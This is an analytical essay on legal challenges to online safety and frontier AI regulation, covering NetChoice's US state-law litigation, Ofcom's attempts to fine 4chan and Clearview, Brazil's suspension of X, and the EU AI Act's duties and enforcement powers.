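Suppose a state law requires 60 services to check their users' ages. A trade association proves that the rule is unconstitutional for eight large social networks but offers no evidence about the other 52. If the rule is constitutional for nearly all of those, eight may be too few to invalidate the whole law, but if it is unconstitutional for 40 of them, the association should win. The judge can't tell which is true without that evidence, so the association loses.

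Something similar happened in Georgia, whose law requires social media platforms to verify ages, get parents' consent before under-16s open accounts, and limit the use of those children's data for advertising. A trial judge blocked the law in June 2025. Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026) reports that the Eleventh Circuit lifted the injunction on 15 October 2026. NetChoice had named nine members as examples of covered companies, but had not given the court a full list of even its own affected members. The appeals court also held that the injunction could not rest on the trial judge's finding that the phrase "commercially reasonable" was too vague, an argument NetChoice had never made.

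The Georgia ruling leaves open whether the law is constitutional. NetChoice could return with better evidence, or a single platform could challenge the law as applied to itself. A frontier AI law might be easier to challenge as a whole if it covered only a few developers and required the same document from each, because a challenger could then describe nearly all of its applications.

### X and the reports on hate speech

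California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to post their terms of service and send the state attorney general a report on them twice a year. The reports had to explain whether and how a company defined six categories of content, including hate speech, disinformation and harassment, and what it did about such content. X Corp sued in 2023. The trial court thought that terms of service were commercial speech and refused to block the law, so the law applied while X appealed.

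In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reversed that decision. X had focused its appeal on the content categories, and the judges held that reports on them went beyond describing a product, because a company would have to reveal whether it believed that a category such as hate speech should be defined and restricted. The judges therefore applied strict scrutiny, which the provisions were likely to fail because California could have asked companies whether they moderated certain categories without making them publish definitions.

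California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce the content-category provisions, which would have revealed the most about moderation to the public. The law still requires companies to post their terms of service and report them to the state, which they had the least reason to resist.

Another court might have decided the case differently. Goldman (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*, points out that the Supreme Court has increasingly signalled that all compelled corporate speech should count as commercial, which would allow courts to apply the *Zauderer* test. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has also been more receptive to disclosure requirements. It reasoned that a platform's moderation policies may be controversial but "the fact that they are what they are is not", provided the state does not tell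 the platform which policy to adopt or which kinds of speech to address.

New York's law came close to breaking that condition, because it defined "hateful conduct" and required platforms to let users report it. The state's highest court in effect saved the law by interpreting it to let platforms comply without repeating the state's definition, as long as their reporting system was broad enough to include such conduct.

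Even a requirement to disclose facts can be unconstitutional if it is too burdensome. At an earlier stage of the Florida case that became *Moody*, the Eleventh Circuit accepted a duty to publish moderation standards but not a duty to give users a detailed justification for every removal. Platforms remove millions of posts a day, and each inadequate explanation could have led to damages. The Supreme Court later vacated that ruling for other reasons but described its own approach to the First Amendment as similar to the Eleventh Circuit's.

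### California's risk assessments

The closest online precedent for a duty to assess risk is California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, also passed in 2022. Under the Act, services that children are likely to use had to write reports on whether their design could harm children, including by exposing them to harmful content, and plan how to reduce the risk.

In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit held that this duty probably violated the First Amendment. The duty made companies "opine" on harm that other people's speech might cause, which the court called "a far cry from" a duty to collect and disclose facts. The judges applied strict scrutiny and suggested less restrictive options, such as incentives for voluntary content filters, education for parents and children, and existing criminal laws. Companies would have sent the reports to the attorney general in confidence, but the court did not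 accept that this put the reports beyond the First Amendment. An American regulator therefore can't rely on confidentiality as much as Ofcom could when it defended its information notices.

It would be a mistake to read this as a ban on all risk assessments.

The court objected to opinions about harmful content. The objection would be weaker for an assessment of, for example, whether a product leaks children's location data. This distinction could also matter for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on frontier AI, because an assessment can mix test results with a company's opinions. xAI has already made compelled speech arguments against AI rules.

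The 2024 ruling sent most of the rest of the design code back for a fuller analysis under *Moody*, and the trial judge blocked it again in 2025. On 12 March, the Ninth Circuit narrowed that injunction in *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026). It found that NetChoice had not shown that the law's coverage or its age-estimation rule was invalid on its face. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the court still blocked the restrictions on using children's data and on "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users. Those provisions relied on phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's well-being, and companies could not tell what they prohibited.

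More than four years after California passed the code, its central duty to assess risk is still blocked. Even the provisions the court unblocked may not be enforced soon. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that California agreed to pause enforcement when NetChoice renewed its challenge after the first appeal, and that the state could do so again.

### Age checks and health warnings in Texas

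The Supreme Court gave states a clearer victory in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). It applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld a Texas law requiring certain commercial pornography sites to verify that their users were adults. The Court reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, and that the law placed only an incidental burden on adults by making them prove their age. Texas had also chosen verification methods that other age-restricted services already used.

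The Fifth Circuit rejected the health warnings about pornography that the same Texas law required. It found that experts disagreed about the health effects, so the warnings were not "uncontroversial" and *Zauderer* did not apply. The court instead applied intermediate scrutiny, which the warnings failed, partly because Texas had not shown that a public information campaign would be ineffective. A trial judge applied strict scrutiny to Colorado's social media warnings and blocked them for similar reasons.

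*Paxton* offers less support for social media laws, because most of what children see on social media is speech they have a right to receive. Before 2026, trial judges blocked most of the age and consent rules they reviewed. Appeals courts have been more willing to let those rules apply.

### Counting NetChoice's cases

Loeb & Loeb's *Children’s Online Privacy in 2026* (2026), a law firm's chart from June, lists the state laws and their status. Combining it with the Congressional Research Service's August survey and the appeal rulings reported through October gives 18 child safety laws that NetChoice has challenged, alone or with others, if Utah's two companion laws count as one. Trial courts blocked 14 of them at least in part:

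| Result on appeal | Number | Laws |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction reversed or vacated | 3 | Florida, Georgia, Ohio |
| Injunction suspended during the appeal | 1 | Mississippi |
| Split ruling | 2 | California's design code and its addictive feeds law |
| Injunction upheld | 1 | Texas's content-filtering rule |
| No appeal ruling reported | 7 | Three Arkansas laws, Colorado, Louisiana, Utah, Virginia |

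By June, no court had blocked the other four laws, which are in Maryland, Nebraska, South Carolina and Tennessee. A trial judge had refused NetChoice's request to block Tennessee's law, but the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and Tennessee, revived the request in late August, according to MediaPost's *Tech Group Can Seek To Block Tennessee Social Media Law, Court Says* (2026).

Most of the 14 injunctions are preliminary, meaning a judge thought the trade group NetChoice was likely to win. Courts issued permanent injunctions against only three laws, in Arkansas, Louisiana and Ohio. The Sixth Circuit has reversed the Ohio injunction, and Arkansas has appealed. NetChoice (2025) counted four permanent injunctions for 2025, but the fourth concerned a Maryland rule that stopped companies from telling customers that a tax had raised their prices.

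NetChoice also chooses which laws to challenge, so 14 out of 18 probably overstates the risk to an average law. Mealey's *Status Of State Laws Monitoring Minors' Social Media Access And Related Litigation* (2025) lists 18 states with laws restricting minors' access to social media as of September 2025, ten of which were in litigation.

### The appeals of 2026

Ohio requires platforms to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 opens an account. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), the Sixth Circuit reversed the permanent injunction against the law on 18 June by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority gave different reasons. One thought the law had to pass strict scrutiny and did, while the other thought NetChoice had failed to provide the evidence *Moody* requires. According to the legal blog internetcases, the lead opinion also held that NetChoice could not assert children's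 rights because its members profit from keeping them online. A split like this gives other courts little guidance on whether such laws are constitutional.

Ohio still can't enforce its law because on 17 August the Sixth Circuit put its own ruling on hold while NetChoice asks the Supreme Court to take the case. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) described the petition as still upcoming on 23 October.

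Florida's law bans accounts for children under 14 on platforms with addictive features and requires a parent's consent at 14 and 15. In 2025 the Eleventh Circuit suspended an injunction against the law, reasoning that it probably passed intermediate scrutiny because it did not restrict older teenagers and limited only accounts, not all access. The court reversed the injunction in October 2026, as Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban* reports.

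The time states lost to injunctions varied widely. Mississippi lost about a month in 2025 before the Fifth Circuit let it enforce its parental consent law. Texas lost about five months after other challengers sued over its law requiring parents' permission for most app downloads. The Supreme Court left that law in force on 6 July 2026 while the lawsuits continue (Totenberg and Martin, 2026, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*). Georgia lost almost 16 months, although no appeals court ever found its law unconstitutional.

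Delay can also hurt the companies. The Supreme Court declined to block Mississippi's law in August 2025, even though Justice Kavanaugh wrote that it was "likely unconstitutional". He thought NetChoice had not met the stricter standard for emergency relief. If he is right about the law, platforms are complying with a rule that a court will eventually strike down.

### Section 230 and interstate commerce

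Challengers often add arguments that do not depend on the First Amendment. Section 230 of the federal Communications Act protects online services from liability as publishers of other people's material and overrides conflicting state laws. The Fifth Circuit relied on it to keep Texas's filtering rule blocked, because the state would have penalised platforms for failing to screen users' posts. The Eleventh Circuit rejected a Section 230 challenge to Georgia's advertising limits, which regulate what platforms themselves do with children's data.

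Companies also argue that a state law can interfere with commerce in other states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. In most of the platform cases, courts have not yet ruled on the substance of that argument.

### Bad drafting or an unfriendly constitution?

Supporters of the laws see many of the losses as drafting errors. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* that California could delete the vague phrases from its design code and keep the limits on data use and manipulation. It adds that newer codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina avoid those phrases. Holland & Knight, however, notes that terms from the California ruling appear in other states' codes. Both can be right, since EPIC names only three states. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, Johnson (2026)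 emphasises how much of California's legislation has survived, though she filed a brief supporting the design code.

Critics think the problem is the laws' aim. Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, calls the laws censorship and blames judges for allowing too many to proceed. Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, wants the Ohio ruling overturned and described it in July as an unusual setback for NetChoice. That setback looks less unusual after the Georgia and Florida rulings in October.

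Arkansas's experience partly supports the critics. After NetChoice defeated its age-verification law, the state passed two more laws on social media, and judges blocked both. One law made platforms liable for designs that lead users to drugs, eating disorders or suicide. The judge found that platforms would have to suppress lawful speech to avoid liability, and more careful wording could not easily fix that.

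The drafting explanation fits the cases about exemptions and vague terms, where a legislature could remove the part the court objected to and keep most of the rule. It fits the cases about content-category reports, risk assessments and health warnings less well, because the courts objected to making companies express a judgement, which was what the state wanted them to do. Parental consent rules are in between. Appeals courts have let several apply, but partly because NetChoice's evidence was incomplete, and the Supreme Court has not decided whether such rules are constitutional.

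States can also redraft a law to avoid court. Utah removed its power to enforce its app store law and left enforcement to private lawsuits. The trade association that had sued the state then agreed to drop its case.

### Australia's under-16 ban

Australia's High Court can strike down legislation, although the country has no equivalent of the First Amendment. The court has inferred from the constitution's provisions on elected government that Parliament may not unjustifiably restrict political communication. This limits Parliament's power but does not give anyone a general right to free speech.

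The Digital Freedom Project, a Sydney-based rights group, used this argument in November 2025 against the ban on social media accounts for under-16s. Reddit filed its own case on 12 December, two days after the ban took effect, according to Michigan Public's *Reddit challenges Australia's world-first law banning children under 16 from social media* (2025). If the court finds the law valid, Reddit wants it to declare that the law does not cover Reddit, according to AAP's *Reddit calls on High Court to slip social media ban*. Reddit says the interaction on its site is not "social", an argument that commentators have called weak.

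*Australia's under-16 social media ban is popular with parents*, published in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, predicts a narrow dispute over whether the ban goes too far. Both sides appear to agree that the ban burdens political communication and that protecting children is a legitimate aim. The court scheduled argument for November 2026, but the ban has applied since December 2025, so Australia has been able to enforce it without first winning the kind of case that held up Georgia's law.

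### Why British judges can't do the same

Parliament can make or repeal any law, and the UK has no written constitution that ranks above ordinary legislation, so courts cannot declare an Act invalid. While the UK belonged to the EU, courts could set aside an Act that conflicted with EU law, but they no longer have that power.

The Human Rights Act 1998 gives judges two weaker tools. They must interpret legislation to fit the European Convention on Human Rights where they can. If they can't, a higher court may declare the legislation incompatible with the Convention, but it stays in force. If a platform persuaded the High Court that a duty in the Online Safety Act violated its freedom of expression, the platform would still have to comply until Parliament, or ministers using a special power to correct the law, changed the duty.

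## Can a regulator reach a company based in another country?

Ofcom struggles to enforce the Online Safety Act against companies with no staff or money in Britain, even though no British judge can strike the Act down. Regulators can usually make a foreign company obey if it has assets in their country or earns enough there to want to stay. Otherwise, they can keep fining it but may never collect. By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed more than £7 million in fines on 11 providers under the Act and received £135,000. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, had apparently paid none of the nearly €100 million European authorities had fined it.

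### Ofcom's demands to 4chan

4chan, an American forum where people post images and messages anonymously, told the court that it has no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States. Ofcom decided that the Act applied anyway, according to the judge's opinion, which Reason quotes. 4chan advertised that it had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7% of its users were British, its second-largest national audience.

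On 14 April 2025 Ofcom ordered 4chan to hand over the written assessment of illegal content risks that the Online Safety Act requires. It also asked for the company's worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither, and on 12 August Ofcom provisionally found a breach. 4chan replied that the First Amendment protected it and that Ofcom had not served the notice properly.

Two weeks later, 4chan and Lolcow LLC, which runs the discussion forum Kiwi Farms, sued Ofcom in federal court in Washington. *4chan and Kiwi Farms ask federal US court to declare unenforceability* (O'Donovan and Gunawardene, 2025) dates the filing to 27 August.

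Ofcom carried on with its case and in October 2025 fined 4chan £20,000 for not answering, plus daily penalties that reached £6,000. In March 2026 it added £520,000 (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). This was £450,000 for failing to use age checks to keep children away from pornography, £50,000 over the risk assessment and £20,000 over the terms of service. When Ofcom sent payment details in July, 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, replied with an AI-generated hamster, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*.

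4chan could have complied without changing anything for its American users. The law firm RPC's note *Ofcom fines 4chan for breaches of Online Safety Act* (2026) points out that the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see.

### Why the American court dismissed the case

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the forums' lawsuit on 15 September 2026. He found that Ofcom was tied closely enough to the British state to be immune under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act.

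The forums then needed an exception, and they relied on the one for commercial activity. They pointed to the fees Ofcom charges platforms, according to Katten's law firm summary, *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void*. They also argued that only private parties can lawfully moderate content in the United States, so Ofcom must have been doing a private party's job, according to Mondaq's *Dear Ofcom Your Case Is Legally Void*. The second argument is clever, but a private company can't demand documents under threat of a criminal conviction. Contreras found that Ofcom had been regulating, which private businesses don't ordinarily do.

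The forums also said it would be perverse for Ofcom to threaten Americans with fines and arrest while nobody could sue it in America. Contreras answered that Congress had made that choice and could change it. He expressed no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights.

### Why Ofcom still can't collect

Immunity stops people from suing Ofcom in America, but it doesn't help Ofcom collect a debt there. Ofcom would first need an English court to order payment and then have to persuade an American court to enforce it. Contreras wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield", and he described two ways they could defend themselves later.

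American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. Contreras cited a 1995 case in which a court in Washington refused to enforce a British libel judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. American courts are also not necessarily required to enforce foreign penal judgments, even constitutional ones, and a regulator's fine could well count as penal. Ofcom would also risk closely related counterclaims if it sued in America, because a foreign state that brings a claim there loses its immunity against them.

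For other regulators, the rule against enforcing foreign penal judgments may be a greater obstacle than free speech law. An American court could decline to enforce a fine for failing to report an accident with an AI model, even if the fine raised no free speech problem.

Contreras did not need these remarks to decide the case, so they don't bind other judges. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, still argues that they show Ofcom can't enforce the Act in America. He has an interest in that reading as 4chan's lawyer, but he is probably right that Ofcom can't collect its fines there. His broader claim is weaker, because by his own count Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four have refused, all of them his clients. That doesn't prove the others fully complied, but it suggests that most felt unable to ignore Ofcom.

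The case has also taken relatively little of Ofcom's staff time. Ofcom's *Resources and costs enforcement action against 4chan* appears to put it at the equivalent of one to three full-time employees between July 2025 and March 2026. Ofcom withheld the total cost, including legal fees.

### Two payers out of eleven

On 20 October 2026 Ofcom's chief executive, Dame Melanie Dawes, gave evidence to the House of Commons committee that covers digital policy and the media. According to the political website Guido Fawkes, quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026), she said that companies had paid two of eleven fines, four of the offending sites had blocked British users, and three were still running unchanged.

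Eleven seems to be the number of companies fined, not the number of fines. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee two weeks earlier, reports 31 fines on 11 providers. Two providers had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total fined.

Dawes also told the committee that if foreign courts obstructed enforcement, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it could not collect its fines. Byrne calls this an admission of defeat, but it concerns only the fines, and a company can change its service without paying one.

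One pornography provider seems to have introduced age checks before paying its fines in full. Ofcom (2026) announced on 4 September that the provider now had the checks in place, and fined it £700,000 for not having them earlier and £30,000 for ignoring an information demand. A month later Ofcom had collected only £135,000 from all the companies it had fined, so the provider cannot have paid in full by then, although British children already had the protection the law was meant to give them. Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, made a similar point when he told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Ofcom's next phase was about "genuinely changing behaviours" as well as fines (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026).

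The collection rate is also low because of which companies Ofcom chose first. Griffiths says much of its early enforcement focused on small services that posed particular risks, the vast majority of them based overseas. He expects larger companies to be more likely to pay, because they typically have British assets. If one refuses, Ofcom can get a court judgment for the debt and send bailiffs. For a company with no British assets, Ofcom may have to hire investigators abroad to find out who runs it and what it owns, and some providers have registered in countries that disclose little of this information.

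Ofcom has had more cooperation from X, which has a business in Britain to protect. Ofcom (2026) said in October that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag.

### Clearview's fines

Clearview AI copies photographs of faces from the public internet and sells searches of its database, mainly to police and security agencies. Britain's Information Commissioner fined it £7,552,800 in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. Clearview had no corporate presence in Britain at the time, although a few British clients had run 721 searches during a trial in 2019 and 2020, according to the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

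Clearview appealed, arguing partly that British data protection law did not cover it. The First-tier Tribunal heard that preliminary issue in November 2022 but did not decide it until October 2023. It ruled for Clearview because the company's customers were foreign law enforcement and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered outside the law's scope.

The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers activities over which EU member states kept control, and that a private company can't rely on it just because its clients are foreign governments. It also broadly interpreted the rule that applies the law to companies abroad if their use of data relates to monitoring people's behaviour. Automated collection and sorting of data for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. The law can also apply if the company's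 customers do the monitoring.

ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) notes that Clearview received permission to appeal in December 2025. The latest step was a Court of Appeal hearing from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's position that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes a submission by Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator, arguing that the appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people, whoever its customers are.

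If Clearview loses, the case will return to the First-tier Tribunal, which still has to decide whether the company broke the law. Clearview was fined more than four and a half years ago.

Other authorities reached a final decision sooner but have not collected any money. Greece fined Clearview €20 million, the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million, and France and Italy also fined it. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that Clearview did not contest most of these decisions and has not paid. A company with no assets to seize in Europe may find it cheaper to ignore a fine than to hire lawyers to fight it.

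In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI. The company's executives could face personal liability, including prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). This risk might worry them more than another unpaid fine, at least if they want to travel to Europe.

### Blocking orders, payment firms and local representatives

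A regulator that can't reach a company may be able to reach the businesses the company depends on. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can ask a court for "business disruption measures", which order payment and advertising firms to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers and app stores to cut off access to it. *Internet* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, confirms that Ofcom can seek these measures wherever the service is based. Internet providers have to operate in Britain to serve British customers, so a court can enforce the order against them without help from an American judge.

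Ofcom wants these powers to go further. It generally has to show a continuing breach, so it can't use them against a company that has blocked British users or fixed its service but still hasn't paid its fine. Griffiths suggested that Parliament let Ofcom seek an order for non-payment alone, and make clear that one order can cover copies of a blocked site. He also wants a lower threshold for interim orders, because they currently require almost as much evidence as full ones.

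There is a good argument for court orders against sites that don't pay their fines. Without them, a site could break the law, be fined, block British users for a while and then return without paying. Making interim orders easier to get would be riskier, because a court could then cut off a lawful service before anyone had proved a breach. Byrne says that 4chan has already accepted that it may be blocked, and that British users could get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which hides their location.

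When a small forum geo-blocks Britain, shutting out visitors from the country, Ofcom gets much of what it wants, because most British children will no longer see the material. Geo-blocking would achieve less against a dangerous AI model. If a developer withdrew its model from Britain, criminals elsewhere could still use it to attack British hospitals. If the developer had released the model for anyone to download, blocking its website would not remove the copies people already had.

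Lawmakers can also require a foreign company to appoint a local representative. The DSA requires this of online services that operate in the EU without a base there, and authorities can hold the representative liable if the company breaks the law. A representative gives the regulator someone to serve with documents, which would have avoided 4chan's argument that it was improperly served. But a company willing to ignore a fine may also ignore the duty to appoint a representative. In Brazil, a dispute over a local representative led a judge to block X across the country.

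### Brazil blocks X for 39 days

In 2024, Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court ordered X to block accounts that he said were spreading disinformation and attacking democracy. X refused, and in August it closed its Brazilian office, saying Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative. Moraes told X to appoint a new representative. On 30 August, after X missed the deadline, he ordered internet providers to block the platform, and a panel of five judges upheld the order within days.

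Moraes also froze the Brazilian bank accounts of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies. He then had about R$18 million transferred from X's and Starlink's bank accounts to the government to go toward X's fines, which totalled about R$28.6 million (US$5 million). X appointed a representative in September, blocked the user accounts as ordered and paid the rest of the fines. Moraes restored access to X on 8 October, 39 days after he suspended it.

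The suspension worked much faster than most of the European fines have, but it also cut more than 20 million Brazilians off from X, and Moraes threatened to fine anyone who used a VPN to get around it R$50,000 a day. Taking money from Starlink for X's debts is also hard to defend, because the two were separate companies with different shareholders. A regulator could copy the pressure on X's revenue without those measures.

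### What the company would lose by leaving

Suppose a forum makes a profit of £40,000 a year from British visitors and Ofcom fines it £520,000. Paying would use up 13 years of its British profits, so it makes more sense for the forum to leave the British market or ignore the fine. A company that makes a profit of £300 million a year in Britain would earn £520,000 in less than a day. Ofcom could fine the larger company far more, but the company would also lose much more if a court cut off its British business.

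| Company and place | Local presence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| X in Brazil | Over 20 million users, money in local accounts | Obeyed and paid after a 39-day suspension |
| X in the EU | A company in Ireland, advertising revenue | Paid or guaranteed its €120 million fine while challenging it |
| 4chan in Britain | Over a million monthly users, no staff or assets | No payment |
| Clearview in the EU | No known assets | No payment |

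Comparing 4chan with X suggests that many local users are not enough for a regulator to reach a foreign company. X also had money in Brazil that a court could seize, and it wanted to keep selling advertisements there.

The largest AI developers resemble X more than 4chan. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have offices in Europe and sell subscriptions and business contracts there, so they have plenty of assets a regulator could seize and would risk losing European business. A small developer that publishes a model for free and has no European staff would be in much the same position as 4chan.

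### A video in Sydney

A regulator cannot control everything a company does abroad just because the company has a local business. In April 2024, a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney. Australia's eSafety Commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts containing video of the attack. X blocked them in Australia, but people there could still see them with a VPN, so eSafety asked the Federal Court to make X hide them from users worldwide.

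Justice Kennett granted a temporary order on 22 April but refused to extend it on 13 May. Australian law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the material, and he did not think this included removing it worldwide. A worldwide order would have decided what people in other countries could see, contrary to the respect courts usually show for other countries' laws. He also thought an American court would very probably refuse to enforce it. eSafety dropped the case in June.

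eSafety had a practical point, since the block in Australia was easy to get around. But if one country could order removal everywhere, a government with much stricter censorship could claim the same power over what Australians see.

An AI regulator could face the same objection if it ordered a developer to retrain or withdraw a model that people use worldwide. Its legal position would be stronger if it made safety testing a condition of selling the model in its own country. The developer might still choose to change the model everywhere because keeping two versions is expensive, but the regulator would not have required it to.

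### Washington takes the companies' side

On 24 September 2026, the US Justice Department applied to support X's challenge to its DSA fine in the EU's General Court. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) quotes a senior official, Brett Shumate, who accused the Commission of trying to reach American companies "not present or operating within its jurisdiction". The department also warned that the fine could affect other American companies that provide digital services in the EU. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens, and that the Commission had plenty of evidence.

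Shumate's argument is weak for the platform, which serves EU users and has a company in Ireland. It may be stronger for X.AI Holdings, the American parent company, which has brought its own case. If the court lets the United States intervene, the US can support X's case but can't add claims. The application's main effect may be political, although Regnier said he did not expect a DSA case to affect relations with Washington.

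Congress is considering stronger measures. The GRANITE Act would stop US state and federal courts from giving effect to penalties and orders that foreign authorities issue under censorship laws, according to R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026). Byrne says that this bill and another, the HOMEFRONT Act, would remove foreign regulators' immunity and let Americans sue them in federal court. That would remove the ground on which Contreras dismissed 4chan's case.

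Neither bill appears to have become law. On 20 October, Byrne described GRANITE as before both the House and the Senate. HOMEFRONT was then a House bill. *The GRANITE Act* (Inserra, 2026), a supportive article from the libertarian Cato Institute, still discussed GRANITE as a proposal on 18 November. Congress's current term ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce any unfinished bill.

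For a company like 4chan, GRANITE's ban on enforcement would mostly confirm what Contreras suggested American courts would do anyway. The right to sue would add more, because a company could get a ruling without waiting for the regulator to try to collect. Alexandersson (2026), in *GRANITE ACT*, an article on a Swedish digital rights site, notes that the bill offers no damages and no power to seize a foreign government's assets. The bill would also do little for the largest platforms, because EU authorities could still enforce decisions against their European subsidiaries and assets. Most frontier AI developers would be in the same position, unless they were willing to give up their European customers.

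## What do frontier AI laws require, and where could they be challenged?

The largest AI developers have customers and assets in Europe, so they can't ignore European rules as 4chan does. The EU's AI Act requires them to assess the risks of their most capable models and report serious incidents, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them. California's SB 53 already imposes similar duties, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. No company appears to have challenged either state law in court, and the Commission has so far only asked developers for information. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

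### Two levels of duty in the EU

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build on its model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of models released under free and open-source licences are exempt from some of these duties. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply.

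Article 55 places four more duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and reduce the systemic risks; protect the models against theft and tampering; and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

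The 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. These rules now start in December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German AI news site, points out that the amendments did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

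### Counting operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers often estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters (the values a model learns) by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data, then multiplying the result by six.

Suppose Calder Systems trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^25, operations. That is just over the EU's threshold but about an eighth of the 10^26 threshold that California and New York use. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations and exceed both thresholds.

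Calder must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the EU threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notification, it can argue that its model's particular characteristics make it an exception that does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, Calder must meet the heavier duties but can ask the General Court to annul the decision. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. The provider can request a reassessment, but only after six months and for new reasons.

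Amazon had no such chance under the DSA to show that its store was harmless. AI developers will therefore find it harder than Amazon did to argue that the threshold itself is unfair, but they have more ways to contest their own classification.

Computing power is still an imperfect measure of risk. An August 2026 op-ed in Tech Policy Press accepts that regulators can measure it before training ends, but warns that developers can stay just under a limit, that better algorithms need less computing power, and that cheap later adjustments can change what a model can do. These are good reasons to let the Commission designate models below the threshold, but weaker reasons for a court to strike the threshold down, given the General Court's reasoning in the Amazon case. To change the threshold, the Commission must use a delegated act, the type of law it failed to use properly in the DSA fee cases.

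### A voluntary code with some legal weight

The Act states the duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 fills in the detail. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Under the safety and security chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, a developer should write a safety framework, follow it, and send the AI Office a report on each model before release. The chapter's deadlines for an initial incident report range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, through five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, to 15 days for some other kinds of serious harm.

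Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

Signing the Code is optional, but a company that follows it can use it to demonstrate compliance, while one that does not has to show that its own methods are adequate. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, says that the AI Office now expects companies to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If that is right, Meta's objection has more force, because the Commission would be judging companies that never signed the Code by its contents. Such a company could argue that the Commission had enforced the Code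 instead of the Act. It could not easily sue over the Code itself, because the Code does not bind companies that have not signed it.

### From a question to a recall

Cornelißen describes the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require access to the model. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Before doing so, it can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, who can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

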